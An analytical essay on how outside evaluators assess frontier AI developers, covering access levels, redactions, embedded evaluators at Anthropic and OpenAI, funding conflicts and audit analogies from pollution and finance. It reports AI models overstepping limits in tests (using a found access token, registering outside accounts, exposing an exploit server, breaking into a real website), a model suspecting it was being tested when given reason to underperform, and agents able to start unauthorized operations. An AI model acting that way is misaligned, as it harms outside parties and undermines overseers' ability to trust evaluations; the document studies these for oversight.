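Reviewers also miss problems that the developer doesn't know about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses. The company had not previously noticed the gap, and it now judged that an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk had been too favourable. Someone who reviewed that assessment on paper would have read that the classifier was in place, and would have had to test the classifier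 itself to find the gap.

A dishonest developer would be harder still to catch. Reviewers take many of the company's answers on trust, and they usually cannot tell whether a set of records is complete. Drug reviewers can check the company's account against registry entries, hospital files and inspectors' findings. An AI reviewer could similarly check the system card against a log that automatically recorded every test run, including abandoned ones, and that the safety team could not edit. Even a complete log would not show tests the developer never started, so someone would also have to agree with the developer beforehand on which tests it must run.

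Outside work before a release does not currently fill this gap at Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five tasks. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

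## What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, whereas it spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The longer project gave METR much more evidence, but Anthropic could still decide how much of it the public would see. A developer separately permits an outside evaluator to see evidence and to publish it, and each permission is worth much less without the other.

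### Levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can include permission to train it further. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change all of the model's internal activity. The table adds evaluators who work inside the company, because some questions are not about the model.

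| Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product only | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | Abilities the safeguards hide, and any danger before release |
| Black-box, before release | That a model can do something dangerous | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, abilities that need better elicitation |
| Grey-box | A closer estimate of the most a model can do, and how often | Behaviour that shows only in the full internal activity |
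| White-box | The most accurate picture of the model itself | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Working inside the company | Whether the company does what it says | Whatever staff conceal or never recorded |

Black-box tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe, partly because safeguards can hide what the model can do. If Fernlab had tested a version of Halden's model without refusal training, it would have learned how many of the 14 blocked break-in tasks the model could complete. Charnock and colleagues still count testing such a version as black-box access.

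An evaluator can also ask to see the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research this access since GPT-5. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it let the model understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Its correct answers are therefore less reassuring than they would seem to an evaluator who couldn't see the reasoning.

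Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model would write one particular forbidden answer, ten tokens long, about once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood in a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its ten tokens. If each is 0.4, the result is about 1 in 10,000. But this works only for wordings the tester thinks to check, and most dangerous advice can be worded in thousands of ways.

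Extra training gives testers a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities, because a model that refuses a task or does it badly may do much better after training on a few relevant examples. White-box methods can reveal more. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which altering a model's internal activity exposed dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

Even with white-box access to a finished model, outside evaluators miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some of the worst accidents could happen then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it would gain if companies accepted the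 argument. The argument is still sound, because nobody can tell from studying a model whether the company's monitoring was switched on.

### Information and time

Evaluators also need information about a model that they can't easily get by testing it. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what data went into training, how the company sets the model up for use, the results of the company's own tests, and what safeguards are in place. A company can disclose each in more or less detail.

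The least a company can offer an outside evaluator about its own tests is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement has some value because the company would be embarrassed if it proved false, but the evaluator can't check it. If the company described its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, the evaluator could judge whether the tests were any good. The most the company can offer is the full transcripts of the tests.

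Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got much less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and AISI each had under a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, a team can run tests it already has and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

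Longer access has drawbacks. Twenty business days (four weeks) is about half the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and its update. A developer that waited for outsiders to finish before every release would slow down considerably. If it keeps working on the model in the meantime, the evaluators may be testing a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

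- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They suggest it for small updates and for models that pose little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for very large jumps in capability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

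These levels would make it easier to describe what an evaluator received, which companies and evaluators now describe differently. Making them a rule is harder, because someone has to decide how capable and risky a model is before the outside tests begin. The developer would usually decide this, and if it underestimated the model, its estimate would also get a weaker outside check.

### How much an outsider can vouch for

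Deep access to a model does not guarantee a trustworthy conclusion. Halden could give Fernlab white-box access to one version of its model while Halden's own staff used a more capable version. Fernlab's report would be accurate about the version it tested but of little use for judging whether the more capable one is safe.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess the company as a whole.

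AAL-4 is the only level at which an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. Every outside review of an AI company so far has therefore depended to some extent on the company's honesty. The researchers also want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, since a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion out of date within days.

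### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest attempt to examine several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations of their own without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

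METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work a tester produced by using them. One excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to withhold.

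METR's pilot also had a large gap, because any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved non-public information for the report. That approval came after the private reports, so a company could read what METR had found and then leave. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out. The option to withdraw could also benefit companies that stayed, since METR knew throughout that a company it upset could leave.

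Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

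Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, the report would be somewhat too favorable even if every sentence in it were true. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission is more useful than a general assurance of independence because readers can infer from it the likely direction of any error. The missing comparisons are a loss, because customers and regulators would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and a company that came last would have had a reason to improve.

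### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the proposal straight away and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment.

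Critics doubted the comparison. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR itself had disclosed the social ties, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. The point about authority is the most serious, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

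Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave them equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that their access to tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

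Under the arrangement, METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes stressed. METR's next publication showed how much the power to require redactions differs from a veto.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

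METR published its assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before the October announcement. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

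METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

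A reader who had only these figures could defend almost any answer between "hardly faster" and "three times as fast". METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to leave out.

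Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. Many people who worry about the pace of AI research would not want one company's methods for speeding it up to spread to all the others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Withholding evidence that experts could read differently matters more than withholding evidence that points clearly one way, because readers lose the chance to disagree with METR's interpretation.

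The timing gave Anthropic a further interest in the report. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. "Improving twice as fast" is bad news mainly for people worried about safety, and it might well please an investor, so that finding doesn't prove that METR can publish bad news about Anthropic at an awkward moment. METR's statement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold is a better test of METR's freedom, because it could bring the company extra obligations.

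Redactions could do less damage if someone besides the company and its evaluator saw the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Redactions could also expire, since a method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. Under one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidentiality lapsed after two years for anything that wasn't a trade secret.

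### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that would work with the company. Apollo Research is to investigate whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them, and whether anyone would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

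Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest public terms for what outside evaluators may see and publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge; the November assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
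| Access | Tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
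| Further limits on publishing | None announced | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

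OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's and fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study. He also notes that OpenAI presented the arrangements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which AI companies signed, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

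Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under the rule about conversations, Apollo can publish this if the system's records confirm it. If no record exists, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since one engineer may be mistaken and formal confirmation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule could also keep important facts from being published, because some of the most damaging facts about a company are remembered by its staff and recorded nowhere.

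The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, because those models are among the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Outsiders can already test the released ones. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model. If it found serious deception in that model and nothing similar in the released models, its public report would cover only the released ones. OpenAI's board would learn more, because the full report goes to the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation.

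### The Forum's five conditions

Six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents organisations that test AI, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, control their own text, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
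- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with staff.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
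- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering work, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on avoiding it.
- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and staff from METR and SecureBio, so some of them would benefit from the better terms they are asking for. The conditions are still a reasonable standard, since most would be as useful to readers of the reports as to the evaluators who write them.

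Anthropic comes close to meeting the Forum's condition on access, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations in its first phase. However, each has its own assignment, so readers will rarely see two teams answer the same question differently. METR's and Apollo's subjects overlap the most, because both involve models that work against their developers.

None of the three arrangements in the table fully meets the condition on redactions. In November, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the Forum's list. The reason Anthropic gave might still fit the list, since methods that would help competitors are arguably intellectual property. Apollo's terms are the best of the three because they rule out removing a finding merely for being unfavourable. But a company could probably find some confidential detail in most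 unfavourable findings.

The right to describe limits partly makes up for this, and all three evaluators have it in some form. It reduces what a company can gain from a redaction. Under the old contracts, a company could remove an awkward passage without anyone knowing it had existed. Now the evaluator can tell readers that the company removed important evidence, and readers can draw their own conclusions, much as Grossman's buyers do when they see an unlabelled box. The right is weaker when every report carries the same notice, because readers can't distinguish a company that hid something alarming from one that hid a trade secret.

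Goodfire is the furthest from the Forum's idea of independence. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is probably better described as second-party work than as an independent assessment.

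The Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and the Forum lists METR and SecureBio among the other early adopters. The standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the European code specifies which kind of access is necessary when. A company and an evaluator could both follow the standard and still disagree about whether a week of black-box access was sufficient. They would at least have to discuss that question, and they would spend less time negotiating the rest of the contract.

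### Retaliation

A company can punish an evaluator without breaking any agreement, for example by not inviting it back. Transluce's published terms let it appeal a refusal or a redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. It can also go to the committee directly. But the terms contain no promise that an unflattering report won't affect the broader assessment planned for 2027. OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team in advance, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use them as a pretext to reject a persistent critic.

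The Forum's letter asks companies to let staff speak candidly to evaluators one to one, but its condition on retaliation covers only the evaluators. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Any company has to be able to act against employees who leak its secrets, and an evaluator's contract doesn't entitle staff to share whatever they like. But an engineer talking to an evaluator may not know exactly which subjects are permitted. After a dismissal, the safest course for staff is to say very little, and the evaluator then loses their candour, which is one of the main benefits of working inside the company. A written list of protected subjects, agreed with the evaluator and given to all staff, would reduce the problem with little effort.

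### Leaks and staff time

Companies have good reason to worry about what evaluators might reveal. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with grey-box access can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it, and criminals would value information about a safeguard's weaknesses.

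Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, since they can't forget how one company solved a problem when they start work at the next. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a long cooling-off period would make some evaluators unavailable in a field that has so few qualified ones.

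An evaluator may be easier to break into than a large company. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The harm was limited because the key worked only for public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

Other industries manage similar risks with ordinary precautions. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. Working on site also helps, because the model never leaves the developer's computers. These precautions address security concerns better than a broad right to redact, because they reduce the risk of a leak without giving the developer control over the conclusions.

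All of this takes up employees' time. They have to set up accounts, answer questions and check drafts for secrets, and those who know enough to do it are often busy with the next model. METR thanked staff at the four companies in its pilot for substantial effort on a process that had no template. For a large company the burden looks modest. METR itself spent about 27 weeks of one person's time on the November assessment, and fifteen interviews over eleven weeks is fewer than two a week. A small developer would find it harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest having one employee coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms such as AEF-1.

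### When an outside test escapes

The most serious harm from outside testing in 2026 occurred during the tests. OpenAI (2026) describes two incidents in July in which its models reached the public internet while outsiders were testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In both cases the testers were using configurations with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

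One was the AISI incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. OpenAI's account adds that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an access token that another company's model had left in public view, and used it to look for a way into the simulated network. Sol also registered accounts with outside internet services. Separately, it made a server inside the test reachable from the internet, with code on it for exploiting a known software flaw. The set-up didn't work, and AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

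The test began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

In the other incident, the evaluator Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. A mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the invented target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for it. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected. By the time OpenAI published its account in August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

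These incidents complicate the case for deeper access. Evaluators learn the most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are off and it has realistic tools, but a mistake can also do the most damage to people outside the test under those conditions. A nonprofit or small company may have fewer security engineers than a developer to catch such a mistake. In-house testing carries the same danger, though. Apollo Research traces another incident, which involved OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, to a much earlier stage of development than the one at which outsiders usually test.

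OpenAI responded by reviewing how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards, and what monitoring and isolation it expects of them. Stricter rules are sensible if they stop a model from attacking a real website, but they would also give OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse the most revealing tests. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a refusal was for safety or to avoid scrutiny if OpenAI published the rules, applied them to its own teams, and let evaluators report every request it turned down.

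## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Even if a developer gives an outside evaluator full access and lets it publish freely, the developer can still influence the result by choosing which evaluator to hire, without asking anyone for a favourable report.

Suppose five competent evaluators differ only in how strict they are, and would wrongly call an unsafe model safe 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 per cent of the time. A developer with an unsafe model that picked an evaluator at random would get a false all-clear 19 per cent of the time on average. One that knew their reputations and picked the most lenient would get a false all-clear 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as the in-house team in the earlier invented example, without any evaluator distorting a result. Over the years, the strict evaluators would also lose work, and the others would notice why.

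Payment puts a second pressure on the evaluator, as it did for the invented Fernlab, which relied on Halden for a third of its income. The developer usually both pays the evaluator and chooses it, but it can do one without the other. METR, for example, takes no fee from Anthropic but works there only by invitation.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution in three seasons each year and sent the regulator a report.

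Hardly anybody checked the audit reports, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to leave a plant after three years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

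The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
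- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. For most plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention.

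| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Plants that auditors placed just under the limit for particles | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that the repeat checks placed there | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

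Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system contribute to the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when their readings are given less weight. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the fall at 28 per cent and report that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

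The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

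The researchers introduced the four changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Two comparisons offer hints about these effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors were also more accurate at plants under the old system when one of their readings at such a plant had recently been checked. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are much weaker evidence than the main result.

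Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with checks. An auditor who was assigned to a plant but paid the old price could not afford the laboratory work. A reformer who copied only the common pool would have little reason to expect the same results. They tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

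### Credit ratings and company accounts

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but the agencies later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the second switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous. The rise would not be expected to be limited to those bonds if Standard & Poor's had only been correcting ratings that were too harsh.

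Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, this arrangement let a bank that failed to get the top rating for a bundle of risky mortgages go to another agency. The agencies had government approval, but that didn't protect the ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge up front, so they earned something even when a bank disliked the rating. That reform is easy to adopt, but the bank can still choose a different agency next time.

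The main worry about financial auditors has been the other work they do for the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed amid fraud, Congress banned auditors from selling their clients several services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial software and internal audits.

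There is little evidence that Congress banned the right services. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) examined whether companies that later had to correct their accounts had paid their auditors more for work beyond the audit itself. They found no clear link for software design or internal audits, but they did find one for a miscellaneous group of other services. Companies that bought tax advice, which the law still allows, corrected their accounts less often. These links may not show cause and effect, because companies decide what to buy. The case for banning auditors from selling other services rests more on principle than on measured harm. The law also still lets companies choose and pay their auditors.

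### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR runs mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several large foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

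METR accepts free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant. Running a capable model on long tasks is expensive, so if a company withdrew free use, METR would have to pay for it or run fewer tests. Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can take them back.

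Donors and governments have interests too. AISI supports METR financially, and METR was to review the July incident, which occurred in a test that AISI had designed. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AISI's support doesn't make METR's review worthless, but readers should know about it, just as they should if Anthropic had paid.

Other evaluators take contracts from developers. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay outside testers and that the payment never depends on what they find. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but testers who hope for another contract still have a reason to please the developer.

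*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes charitable money as unpredictable and too scarce for the amount of evaluation governments now want. The mapping of 75 system cards found that there are also few funders. If two or three large donors lost interest in AI safety, the evaluators that refuse company money would be the first to shrink.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

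In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models through Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists attacks on models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards among the planned work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

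Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture offers its customers "a ready-made bench of Claude experts", and the two companies have launched a cybersecurity product together.

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant commercial ties to the company being assessed. On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet that condition. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for businesses to use, Accenture would have to explain to its customers why it had been selling them Claude.

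Financial regulators treat this kind of tie as disqualifying. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months. The firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while earning money by helping customers install PeopleSoft's products.

Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client far more easily than Fernlab could afford to lose Halden, because $200 million a year of evaluation work would be about 0.3 per cent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. It can also supply far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and it knows how businesses use AI. But Accenture makes money by installing AI in businesses, so it has a financial interest in not finding that AI is too dangerous to install. That interest extends beyond Anthropic to the whole market. Constellation Research's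 *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

Accenture's work could still be useful because Faculty's staff may find real weaknesses, and Anthropic also has other evaluators. But readers should treat Accenture's reassurances as second-party evidence. Anthropic could make them more credible by having METR or SecureBio repeat a random share of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for paying for independent evaluation.

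### Taking the choice away from the developer

Most proposed remedies take some control over payment or selection away from the company, but they remove different amounts of it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | No single client can stop an evaluator's pay | Perhaps $10 million to $50 million a year for each large developer | Companies can leave a voluntary pool |
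| Assignment by a third body | Developers cannot shop for leniency | Expert staff to make the match, and time for new evaluators to learn a company's systems | Too few evaluators to choose from |
| Accreditation | Evaluators must prove they are competent | Examinations, inspections and renewals | A competent evaluator can still want to please its client |
| Licensed verification organisations | One legal system sets standards, access and oversight | Several new institutions | Licensed firms can compete by being lenient if companies still choose |
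| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | Developers cannot decide who tests their products | Little money, but some abuse by people who only pretend to do research | It covers only what the public can use |

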